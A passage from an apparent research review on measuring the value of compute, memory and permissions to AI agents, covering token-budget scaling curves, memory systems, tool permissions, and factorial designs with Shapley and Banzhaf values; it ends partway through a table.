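A tool's description can hurt performance even if the agent never calls the tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models simple questions that needed no tool. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool available and 63.5% with a related but unnecessary one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the worst affected, falling from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool less than 8% of the time. When asked about an anemometer, for example, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding one sentence to the instructions restored most of the lost accuracy, so an effect measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

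This finding is a reason not to follow Jarmak's recommendation to drop tasks from a tool comparison if the agent never calls the tool, at least when measuring breadth. Dropping those tasks would exclude both the harm from unused tools and the tasks where the true effect is zero, and so exaggerate how widely the tool helps. The recommendation does make sense for studying what the tool's output contributes.

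Withdrawing permission to use a resource is sometimes a cleaner test of what it adds. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), models first wrote and ran a successful program. The researchers then left the program and its output in view but told the models that they could run nothing more. Accuracy on the next problems stayed below 1%, so seeing the program did not make up for losing permission to run it.

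### Measuring a curve

Comparing a resource with nothing measures the effect of only one amount of it. Lyu and colleagues varied how long a plan DeepSeek-V3.2 could write before revising its 40 hardest failures. It scored 0.298 with no plan, 0.489 with a plan of up to 256 tokens, 0.610 with 2,048 tokens, and 0.600 with 4,096. An on-off test at 4,096 tokens would show a gain of 0.30, but it would not show that the first 256 tokens provide most of that gain. Nor would it show that an agent that already has 2,048 tokens has little reason to seek more.

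Reasoning settings are harder to interpret because "low" and "maximum" aren't quantities. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three settings on two coding agents. They estimated the trend from the difference between the highest and lowest settings, and the curvature from how far the middle setting's result was from the average of the other two. Higher settings used far more tokens, but token use correlated only weakly with performance for one agent (0.28) and almost not at all for the other (0.01). They ran each configuration only once, so they could easily have missed small gains.

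Information comes in graded amounts if each version includes the one before, such as half of a data set and then all of it. Different facts don't always build on each other this way. Lyu and colleagues found that telling models where a repair belonged had no benefit by itself, while telling them what it had to do gave 17% to 57% of the benefit of the full specification. Models needed both facts to get the full benefit.

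A permission can be limited to a set number of uses, such as one program run, then three, then ten. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, the larger of two models often needed only one run on a hard problem, while the smaller needed several rounds of running and revising. Permissions can also widen in steps, from reading files to editing them, running code and using the network. These steps have an order, but there is no natural way to measure the distance between them.

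For memory, the researcher can vary the number of records or how far back they go. *VibeMemBench* reports that an agent using one memory system scored lower than it did with no memory, at every number of records from one to five. A test with only one record could not have shown whether the agent just needed more.

### Which agent the effect is for

All these comparisons use the same agent in both arms. The result can differ from the value of the resource to an agent that has trained with it, or to the best possible agent:

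- **Present agent:** the current agent's expected reward with the resource, minus the same agent's expected reward without it.
- **Retrained agent:** the expected reward of an agent trained and tested with the resource, minus that of an agent trained and tested without it, by the same procedure.
- **Best possible agent:** the highest expected reward that any policy could earn with the resource, minus the highest that any policy could earn without it.

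Ma and colleagues measured how the zoom tool's effect changed during training by testing 21 saved versions of each model with and without the tool. For Qwen2.5-VL, which had not previously been trained with the tool, the effect was slightly negative at first and later became positive. For Qwen3-VL, which had, the effect started positive but shrank because the model improved faster without the tool than with it.

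Retraining an agent without a resource can reveal a benefit that removing the resource at test time would miss. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent trained with image tools had largely stopped using them by the end of training, so removing them then would presumably have made little difference. But an agent trained without tools finished 1.1% lower. The gap is small, but it may mean that using the tools early helped the first agent learn.

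Nobody can test the best possible agent directly. Zhang and colleagues got a rough ceiling by replacing the calculator's output with the correct final answer, which raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.08% to 89.20%. Because the replacement deliberately leaks the answer, the increase shows how much accuracy the model was losing in its calculations, not how much an ideal user of a real calculator would gain.

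Training adjusts the agent according to its own attempts, so the effect for the present agent is the one that best predicts what training will reinforce next. It has to be measured again as the agent changes. Suppose the coding agent has the following pass rates on the library bug (all figures invented):

| Agent | Without web access | With web access | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
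| Retrained | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| Best possible | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 |

The current agent does worse with web access because it trusts old forum answers. Training with access teaches it to use the web well. The best possible agent gains almost nothing from access, since it can nearly always work out the new function name from the library's source code on disk.

Suppose the current agent, given web access, ignores it in half its attempts and passes 50% of those. It follows forum answers in 40% of attempts and passes 27.5% of those. In the remaining 10%, it reads the library's release notes and passes 80%. Its overall pass rate is therefore 0.44. Training will make the agent follow forum answers less often and read release notes more often, so the effect of web access can rise from −0.06 towards a positive value. If the agent never opened the release notes, it would learn from the same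 training to stop searching, and the gain of 0.25 would never appear.

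## What compute, memory and permissions have been found to add

Most published experiments measure how much a resource helps an agent as it is, without retraining the agent. Compute has the most evidence of this kind, partly because one long run also shows what the agent had achieved at every smaller budget.

### Compute

The widest comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. The token limit for each attempt ranged from 5 to 30 million, depending on the benchmark, and counted both input and output. When the context grew too long, the harness replaced earlier steps with a summary. Agents could submit unlimited answers, and in half the attempts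 they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest in common use to the largest tested. The last column shows that gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Budgets compared (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16M and 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
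| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3M and 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1M and 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 and 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 and 10M | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose nearly as much per doubling of the token budget as scores on FrontierMath. The total gain on TerminalBench seems small because the budget rose by only about a third. No model's curve on TerminalBench had flattened by 10 million tokens, while every model's curve on HealthBench had flattened within 16,000. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

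Performance on SWE-Bench Pro improved little, partly because its usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The same resource can therefore look valuable or nearly worthless on the same tasks, depending on how much the agent already has.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when an agent can search, revise and check its work. A coding agent can test its program by running it, whereas on HealthBench the models had no tools and little to check a medical answer against. But the models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, and their scores still rose by 8 points there, even without feedback on which answers were right.

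On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 10 to 20 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, so each extra token adds about a tenth as much. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the same pattern for seven models on two long simulated attacks, with no plateau. However, McFadyen and colleagues found plateaus for two of five models on the longer attack. One was the oldest model, which apparently lacked the ability to get further. The other was the newest, which levelled off after completing most of the steps.

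Differences in task length help explain why the curves rise so steadily. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A larger budget therefore helps mainly with tasks that were too long for the old budget but fit within the new one. About 8% of AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. In a suite with no such tasks, raising the budget past 10 million tokens would appear to add nothing.

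AISI also estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a flatter curve in a chart that METR published for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. The length of task each agent can manage rises with spending and then stalls, while the human curve stays fairly straight. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the tasks differ and AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

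Most of these curves come from truncating long runs afterwards, not from separate runs with different budgets. Success at a given budget is the share of attempts that had produced a correct answer by that point. This curve can never fall, even if an agent later replaces a good answer with a bad one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in attempts without feedback, success was lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. If only the final answer is rewarded, a larger budget could be harmful on some of those tasks.

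An agent that knows it has a limit of 1 million tokens might plan differently from one that is 1 million tokens into a longer run. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) notes that results from these two situations are comparable only if the agent's actions don't depend on what it expects to happen later.

Sorting runs by how many tokens they happened to use would be worse. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where language models control robots, Claude Opus 5 took a median of 131 turns in failed attempts and 97 in successful ones, presumably because a struggling agent keeps trying. Money is also an awkward measure. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token of the three Claude models but cost $93.30 per success, compared with $11.20 for Claude Fable 5.1.

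Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, came closer to granting extra compute directly. Their agents had 5 million tokens to label millions of items, too many to read one by one, so they had to write a program or train a small model. The harness cut off 21 of 60 runs at the token limit, and the researchers repeated those 21 without the cut-off. Claude Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. GPT 5.6 Sol more than doubled its score at extracting product details but gained only 0.07 at judging search results. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers repeated only runs that had hit the limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file.

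In the other 39 runs, the agent stopped by choice. One agent mistook the first 49 items for the whole set and finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused, so a larger budget would have made no difference.

Extra tokens also add little if the agent uses them badly. In He and colleagues' test of reasoning settings, median token use at the highest setting was about three times that at the lowest for Claude Code and 2.4 times for Codex, but average scores improved on only two of the four measures. For agents that operate websites, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that considering more candidate actions at every step helped inconsistently, and proposes using extra tokens only when the candidates disagree.

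Another option is to divide the tokens among several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that splitting the largest budget among ten attempts, instead of using it on one long attempt, raises the chance of at least one success from 0.42 to 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 0.67 to 0.70 on SWE-Bench Pro. To achieve those success rates in practice, the agent would also have to identify the successful attempt.

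*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares longer runs with repeated independent attempts over budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using four agent systems and four benchmarks. It measures quality in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of ten independent attempts has ten-to-one odds against a single further attempt, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Longer runs kept improving throughout, but their rate of gain peaked and then declined. Once that rate falls permanently below 400 points per tenfold increase, spending additional tokens on new attempts improves quality more than extending the run.

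### Memory

In *FlexA-Mem*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) varied how much text an agent could see at each step. Their agent, based on GPT-5.4 mini, worked on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as sending money, that agents carry out through the programming interfaces of nine apps. They limited each prompt to 4,000 or 6,000 tokens, including the instructions and the latest steps. Their memory system, FlexA-Mem, stores the full text of every past step. At each new step, it shows the agent a short timeline of its actions so far and fills the remaining space with the most relevant stored passages.

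The table gives completion rates, as percentages, for AppWorld's 417 harder tasks and for 480 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with prompts limited to 8,000 tokens except in the full-history condition.

| What the agent sees | AppWorld, 4,000 | AppWorld, 6,000 | SWE-bench, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest steps only | 8.6 | 22.5 | 62.3 |
| Past passages found by keyword | 7.2 | 14.1 | 60.4 |
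| FlexA-Mem | 40.3 | 62.4 | 66.5 |
| Full history | 62.1 | 62.1 | 67.9 |

With FlexA-Mem, another 2,000 tokens of prompt space raised the agent's score by 22 points, matching its score with the full history. The same increase added 14 points when the agent saw only its latest steps, and 7 points with keyword search. The benefit of extra prompt space therefore depends on how well the harness fills it.

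Memory mattered far less for software repairs, where an agent that saw only its latest steps scored less than 6 points below one with the full history. On AppWorld, the gap was 40 points even at 6,000 tokens. The larger prompt may explain part of the difference. A coding agent may also need less memory because it can reopen a file and see its own edits, whereas an AppWorld agent that can no longer see that it has logged in and read the documentation has to do both again.

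Pass rates can understate this drawback. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 147 tasks they hadn't used before, with their predictions fixed in advance. The agent completed 76.9% of them with FlexA-Mem at 4,000 tokens and 77.6% with the full history, a difference well within chance. But it took an average of 26.9 steps with FlexA-Mem, compared with 16.0 with the full history. Most of FlexA-Mem's success came from the timeline, since the agent completed 76.2% of the tasks with the timeline and no recovered passages.

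On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about old conversations, keyword search reached 78.4% accuracy with 4,000 tokens, but on AppWorld's harder tasks it did slightly worse than showing only the latest steps. A question usually names its subject, which gives the search something to match, whereas an agent about to send money has no similar prompt to look up its earlier login.

That difference limits what can be inferred about agents from the most detailed study of why memory fails. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, stored as raw text, extracted facts or summaries. Averaged over these storage formats, accuracy was 57.1% when entries were retrieved by keyword, 73.4% when they were retrieved by similarity of meaning, and 77.2% when both methods were used and a second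 model ranked the results. The storage formats differed less. Averaged over the retrieval methods, accuracy was 72.7% for raw text, 66.3% for facts and 68.7% for summaries.

Yuan and colleagues then used a model to classify the wrong answers. Retrieval failures, where the system didn't supply enough information, affected 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the combination. Failures of use, where the tested model had at least one relevant entry but still answered wrongly, affected 4% to 8% of all questions, or 6% to 10% of those without retrieval failures. For the tested model, better retrieval would have added much more than better reasoning about the entries it received.

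Both categories can include errors that have other causes. Retrieval failures include details that the memory never stored, such as a date left out of a summary. If a question needs two entries and the system finds only one, the error can count as a failure of use. Memory improved between 46% and 79% of the answers compared with having no memory, but this is weak evidence of breadth because the questions were about conversations that the model could know about only through memory.

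A larger memory doesn't necessarily help. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, built one memory of 27,021 entries from the conversations behind 500 questions, then deleted the 9.8% that scored lowest on measures such as age and frequency of use. The answers matched the wording of the correct answers as well as before, while judged accuracy fell by 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 0.6. The deleted entries added little or nothing, though a different set of questions might have depended on them.

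### Permissions

The evidence on permissions is thin, and much of it comes from experiments with another purpose. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, let agents submit more than one answer. Scoring the best answer instead of the first raised success by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when agents learned whether each answer was correct and 9 when they didn't. Because any correct answer counted, this scoring could not reveal harm from permission to resubmit.

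*Interaction Scaling* (2026) gives more direct evidence on whether trying out a solution before submitting it helps. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding tasks, either by reasoning alone or in a loop where it received feedback and revised its program. With 5,000 tokens, it solved 73.3% by reasoning alone and 93.3% with the loop. With 1,000 tokens, it solved 60.0% by reasoning alone and 57.8% with the loop. The 20-point gain at 5,000 tokens amounts to three tasks, and it may not be due to feedback alone, because the loop also changed how the model divided its tokens.

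The largest effect is in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, where models failed almost completely once they could no longer run programs. Being able to run programs made an unusually large difference on those problems, so the result doesn't show how often that permission would matter in ordinary work.

Agents can also run code without benefiting from it. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for patterns in agents' records. In one example finding, the agent had used Python for 112 wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, and in 94 of them the code ran without errors but misrepresented the problem. The finding doesn't include a comparison with agents that had no Python, which might have made other mistakes.

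Xu and colleagues report one run of their coding agent without web access, and it resolved 67.4% of issues. That figure would be consistent with 64 of 95 issues, and in the main experiment the same agent resolved 68 of a set of 95 (71.6%). If the two sets are the same, the gap is four repairs, too few to distinguish from chance. Even a reliable gap could be partly due to the agent finding published fixes online.

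A better study would test one agent on the same mixed suite of tasks while widening its permissions from reading files to editing them, then running code, and finally using the web. The suite should include tasks for which a given permission has no obvious use, because an unused tool can still lower scores. Besides the usual controls for tokens, tool descriptions and leaked solutions, researchers should record the fraction of runs in which the agent uses each permission it has, so they can tell whether a permission was useless or the agent ignored it.

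Such a study needs many tasks. If scores vary as much as in the earlier example of paired tasks, the 95% interval would extend about 3 points either side of the estimate with 400 tasks, and about 14 points with 15 tasks.

### Comparing the three resources

Ten times as many tokens added 12 points on FrontierMath, 50% more room in the prompt added 22 points on AppWorld, and feedback added 20 points on a set of 15 coding tasks. These gains can't be used to rank the resources because they come from different models and tasks, and there is no natural common unit for a larger token budget, a longer prompt and a permission.

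Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. McFadyen and colleagues used the same models and harness throughout, so the difference between their FrontierMath and HealthBench results comes from the tasks and the budget ranges, not the agents. Xu and colleagues likewise used one model for both AppWorld and SWE-bench. No comparison of similar quality shows how the value of a permission differs between kinds of task.

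Xu and colleagues also compare compute and memory using the same model and tasks, which is rare. On AppWorld's 168 standard tasks, they tested both a longer prompt and a higher step limit with FlexA-Mem and with masking, a simpler method that hides old tool outputs.

| Limits | FlexA-Mem (%) | Masking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens per prompt, 60 steps | 64.3 | 35.7 |
| 6,000 tokens per prompt, 60 steps | 78.0 | 60.1 |
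| 4,000 tokens per prompt, 150 steps | 80.4 | 33.9 |

The amounts here can be compared in tokens. The agent can read at most 240,000 tokens over a whole task in the first row, 360,000 in the second and 600,000 in the third, excluding the calls that write FlexA-Mem's records. Two runs of the same set-up can differ by nearly 5 points, so the difference between FlexA-Mem's gains of 14 and 16 points could be noise, though the longer prompt achieved its gain with fewer tokens. With masking, the longer prompt added 24 points and the 90 extra steps added nothing, apparently because the agent kept losing track of its earlier work and repeating it.

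## Resources that replace or reinforce one another

Suppose an agent has to open a locked door and has two identical keys. It can still open the door after losing either one, so an experiment that removes one resource at a time would show no benefit from either key. An experiment that starts with no keys and adds one resource at a time would show the whole gain for each key, because the agent always fails without a key and always succeeds with one.

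The errors are reversed if the door has two locks, each with its own key. An agent that loses either key can't get through, and giving one key to an agent with none doesn't help. The table shows the chance of getting through in each case.

| Keys held | Both keys fit one lock | Each key fits one of two locks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Key A only | 1 | 0 |
| Key B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

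Two resources are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if having one makes the other more valuable. A coding agent that needs the new name of a library function can find it in a documentation file or on the web, so the file and web access are substitutes. Permission to download a package and permission to install it are complements, because neither is much use alone.

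Removing components one at a time is still the usual test, but its results are easy to misread. *NoeVera* (2026) describes a system that combines several kinds of search with a simulator. Removing any one component lowered the system's overall score of 0.80 by at most 0.03, while replacing the whole arrangement lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. *NoeVera* attributes the gains to components working together. But the losses from removing the system's four groups of search methods one at a time add up to 0.10, so components that each contribute a little independently could produce the same figures.

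### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of the resources on the same tasks, so researchers can see what each resource adds when any of the others are present. Testing n resources requires 2^n combinations, so three resources require eight.

A factorial design needs fewer runs than the number of combinations suggests, because every run helps to estimate every effect. Suppose a researcher has 160 runs to study three resources. Testing the resources one at a time takes four arms of 40 runs, and each effect is estimated by comparing 40 runs with 40. A factorial design has eight arms of 20 runs, but each resource is present in four arms and absent in four, so its average effect is estimated by comparing 80 runs with 80. Interactions are harder to estimate, and the standard error for a pair's interaction is twice that for a single resource's average effect.

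The number of arms still doubles with every added resource, so some researchers test only a fraction of the combinations. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that writes input files for a simulator of underground rock and fluids. They tested four additions: a semantic search tool for the documentation, notes distilled from earlier tasks, a tool for checking the agent's files, and an automatic check whenever the agent tried to finish. They point out that testing additions one at a time will miss a benefit that appears only when two are combined. Their main design used the eight of the sixteen combinations that had an even number of additions.

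This half-fraction keeps each addition's average effect separate from the interactions of pairs, but it mixes those interactions with one another. The eight results would look the same, for example, whether search and the automatic check reinforced each other or the notes and the checking tool did. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its eight-condition design. A half-fraction can therefore show which resources matter on average, but not which ones replace each other.

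The clearest effect in the experiment by Ho and colleagues was that semantic search lowered scores. On the tasks they used for choosing components, the four combinations with semantic search scored between 0.857 and 0.893, and the four without it scored between 0.910 and 0.921. The agent could already search the same files by keyword, so semantic search was partly redundant.

### Marginal contributions, Shapley values and interactions

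Let v(S) be the expected reward when the agent has the set of resources S. The marginal contribution of resource i to S is

v(S with i) − v(S).

A resource's per-task effect is its marginal contribution to one particular set of other resources, those the agent had in the experiment. With n resources, each has 2^(n − 1) marginal contributions, one for each subset of the other resources. Two common ways to average these contributions come from game theory and treat the resources as players who share a joint payoff.

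The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, imagines adding the resources one by one in random order. It is the average of what resource i adds when its turn comes:

Shapley value of i = sum over S of [|S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of resources in S. The Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who wrote about weighted voting in the 1960s, gives every set the same weight:

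Banzhaf value of i = [1 / 2^(n − 1)] × sum over S of [v(S with i) − v(S)].

If two identical keys open the same lock, key A adds 1 to an agent that has neither key and 0 to an agent that already has key B. Both formulas weight these cases equally, so both give key A a value of 1/2. If there are two locks and the agent needs both keys, key A adds 0 to an agent with no keys and 1 to an agent with key B, so both values are still 1/2. These averages avoid the extreme errors of one-at-a-time tests, but they are the same whether the agent needs either key or both.

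The interaction of the pair can. It is how much the value of one resource changes when the other is present:

interaction = v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither).

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the identical keys and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the two locks. A negative interaction indicates that the resources are substitutes, and a positive one indicates that they are complements. When there are other resources, researchers usually average the interaction over the combinations of those resources.

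Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ once there are three resources. If three keys all fit one lock, a key adds something only when the agent has none of the others. Each key comes first in a third of the orders in which the keys could be added, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Only one of the four possible sets of other keys is empty, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. Shapley values always add up to the total gain from having every resource, so they are suitable for dividing credit. For measuring breadth, the Banzhaf value is easier to interpret because it is the average benefit if each other resource is equally likely to be present or absent. If the researcher knows which other resources the agent will have, the marginal contribution to that set is a better measure than either.

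A negative interaction can also be misleading, because it can arise even when neither resource interferes with the other. Suppose one resource solves a task in half of all attempts, another does so independently in half, and the agent always fails without them. With both, the agent succeeds 75% of the time, so the interaction is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. It is negative because either resource would be enough in a quarter of attempts, but each of those attempts counts as only one success.

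Averaging over tasks can hide interactions between resources. If half the doors in a suite open with either of two keys and the other half require both, an agent with one key opens half the doors and an agent with both opens all of them. The average interaction is zero, as it would be if the keys contributed independently, even though they are perfect substitutes on half the doors and perfect complements on the rest.

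### From games to agents

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe their work as the first to apply Shapley values to language-model agents. They divided an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Each module ran on either a small default model, Llama3-8B, or the stronger model under test, and they tested all sixteen combinations on tasks from shopping to theorem proving. A module's Shapley value therefore measures the benefit of upgrading it rather than of including it.

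These values varied greatly between tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the test model, upgrading the action module was worth 0.66 in theorem proving but 0.07 in operating a computer by typed commands. Upgrading the reasoning module was worth 0.06 in theorem proving and 0.46 in operating a computer.

The values also depended on the default model. Yang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-3.5 on the robot tasks and checked whether each pair of test models kept the same ranking. For the reasoning module, 92% of pairs did, compared with 58% for the reflection module, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Such a value therefore needs a stated baseline for both the module and the rest of the agent.

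Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical, since 8 tools have 256 combinations and 20 have over a million. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates Shapley values from a sample of the combinations, using about 130 runs for 8 tools. But the sample is a fixed fraction of all combinations, so its size still doubles with each extra tool. Sampling random orders for adding the tools avoids this, because the researcher can choose how many orders to draw.

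*AgentSHAP* also doesn't measure usefulness directly. It scores each response by its similarity to the one the agent gives with all its tools, so a tool that reliably leads the agent to a wrong answer would get a high value. Horovicz acknowledges that the method doesn't measure interactions between tools either.

### Computation, information and feedback

Lyu and colleagues provide the most careful factorial evidence. Besides the 194 failed attempts at short programming problems, they saved 126 failed repairs of real projects from SWE-bench Verified. A model revised each saved failure once with each of the eight combinations of three resources, and the researchers repeated this three or five times.

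Computation was one extra call in which the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of diagnosis and planning but could not use tools. For the short problems, information was the program's specification. Feedback for these problems was a report from running the failed program on public tests, with up to five failing inputs and their expected outputs. The score was the fraction of hidden tests that the revised program passed.

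The table gives the average scores of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the short problems.

| Resources supplied | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the others | 0.448 | 0.526 |
| Information | 0.627 | 0.657 |
| Computation | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Computation and information | 0.734 | 0.730 |

Feedback adds 0.078 on its own, 0.030 alongside information, and nothing alongside computation, and it reduces the result by 0.004 alongside both. Its Banzhaf value is the unweighted average of these four effects, 0.026. Its Shapley value is slightly higher, 0.030, because it gives more weight to the cases where feedback is added first or last. Removing feedback from the full set would therefore suggest that it is useless, while testing it only on a bare prompt would overstate its unweighted average effect threefold.

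The next table gives Banzhaf values for all six models, from the lowest score without help to the highest.

| Model | Score with no resources | Computation | Information | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.338 | 0.131 | 0.108 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.448 | 0.110 | 0.136 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.535 | 0.101 | 0.129 | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.732 | 0.053 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.813 | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.019 |
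| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.817 | 0.007 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

The value of computation falls from 0.131 to 0.007 as models become more capable, while the value of information stays between 0.06 and 0.14. The value of feedback never exceeds 0.033, although three of the four models that could choose a resource nearly always chose feedback.

Strong models have little room to improve, which could explain part of the decline. Lyu and colleagues therefore looked at 24 failures on which all six models scored below 0.5 without help. On these, information was worth between 0.12 and 0.25, while computation was worth only about 0.03 to the two strongest models, too little to distinguish from zero. Limited room for improvement therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole decline, though 24 failures is a small sample. Differences between developers may also contribute, since the value fell only from 0.131 to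 0.101 within the Qwen family.

The ranking of resources also depends on how the researcher supplies them. When Qwen3-14B used its built-in reasoning mode instead of the separate planning call, computation was worth 0.120 and information 0.116, so information no longer ranked above computation. Even a stable ranking of averages wouldn't hold for every task, because for 28% to 45% of the failures, depending on the model, the best single resource was not the one that was best on average.

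The placebo comparison showed that the specification helped because of its content, but that content came from someone who knew the solution. On the real projects, the researchers also tested five pieces of code found by keyword search, which a deployed agent could obtain. Their effect was between −0.002 and 0.009, far smaller than that of a specification, and with them in place neither computation nor feedback had a detectable effect. The search method was simple and used only once, so an agent that can refine its search after reading what it finds might do better.

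Lyu and colleagues had predicted that computation would make information and feedback more valuable, but they found the opposite on the short problems. They tested three pairs of resources for each of six models, once on all failures and once on those where the model scored below 0.5 without help. Of these 36 interactions, 21 were significantly negative and none was significantly positive. Computation and feedback were the clearest substitutes for the Qwen models, with interactions of −0.090, −0.056 and −0.045 from the smallest model to the largest. A model that works through its program carefully can apparently find many of the errors that a test report would reveal.

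Most interactions were more negative on the difficult failures, which suggests that a ceiling on scores doesn't cause them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some failures count as difficult only through bad luck in the runs without help. Calculating the interaction involves adding the score without help, so selecting unluckily low scores makes the interaction more negative. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't rely on the size of the change. On the real projects, no interaction was significant when the information was a specification.

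Different pieces of information can complement each other. Telling a model both where a repair belonged and what the repair had to do helped by 0.034 to 0.115 more than the sum of the two separate effects. Whether information appears to have diminishing returns therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides it.

### When the agent can try again

All these figures are for a single revision. Over a longer run, feedback can also help an agent decide whether to stop, and it can prompt many further attempts. Lyu and colleagues chose not to measure these benefits.

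A third factorial study, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), got a different result. GPT-5.2 translated 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The three resources were error messages from the Lean compiler, tools for looking up definitions, and drafts from a smaller specialist model. The agent could take up to 24 steps. The table gives the percentage of translations that compiled and that two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rated faithful to the original.

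| Other resources | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| Drafts | 24.50 | 58.75 |
| Search | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| Drafts and search | 36.00 | 60.50 |

Compiler feedback added 32.3 points on average, search 6.8 and drafts 0.9. In the single revisions that Lyu and colleagues studied, feedback added at most 3 points. Repeated attempts probably explain much of the difference, but the graders differed too. A translation that didn't compile scored zero, so compiler feedback showed the agent directly whether it had met the grader's first condition. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the public tests were different from the hidden tests that determined the score.

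Search and compiler feedback were strong substitutes. Search added 12.4 points without feedback and 1.2 with it, an interaction of about −11. Both gave access to the same installed library of definitions, so the agent could learn from an error message much of what it could otherwise look up. Drafts raised the score by 3.9 points without feedback and lowered it by 2.0 when feedback was available.

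A substitute that adds almost nothing to the score can still save effort. Among agents with feedback but no drafts, those that also had search called the compiler 30% less often. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues suggest that these agents looked up names before compiling instead of finding them by trial and error. If the reward included a penalty for each compiler call, search would have a larger effect.

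### Larger sets that do worse

Adding components can also make an agent perform worse. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 subsets of five harness components: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning, and reflection after each step. Several are mainly added instructions, so they are resources only in a loose sense. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards. It had up to four steps per problem on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article, and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

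| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.028 | 0.023 |
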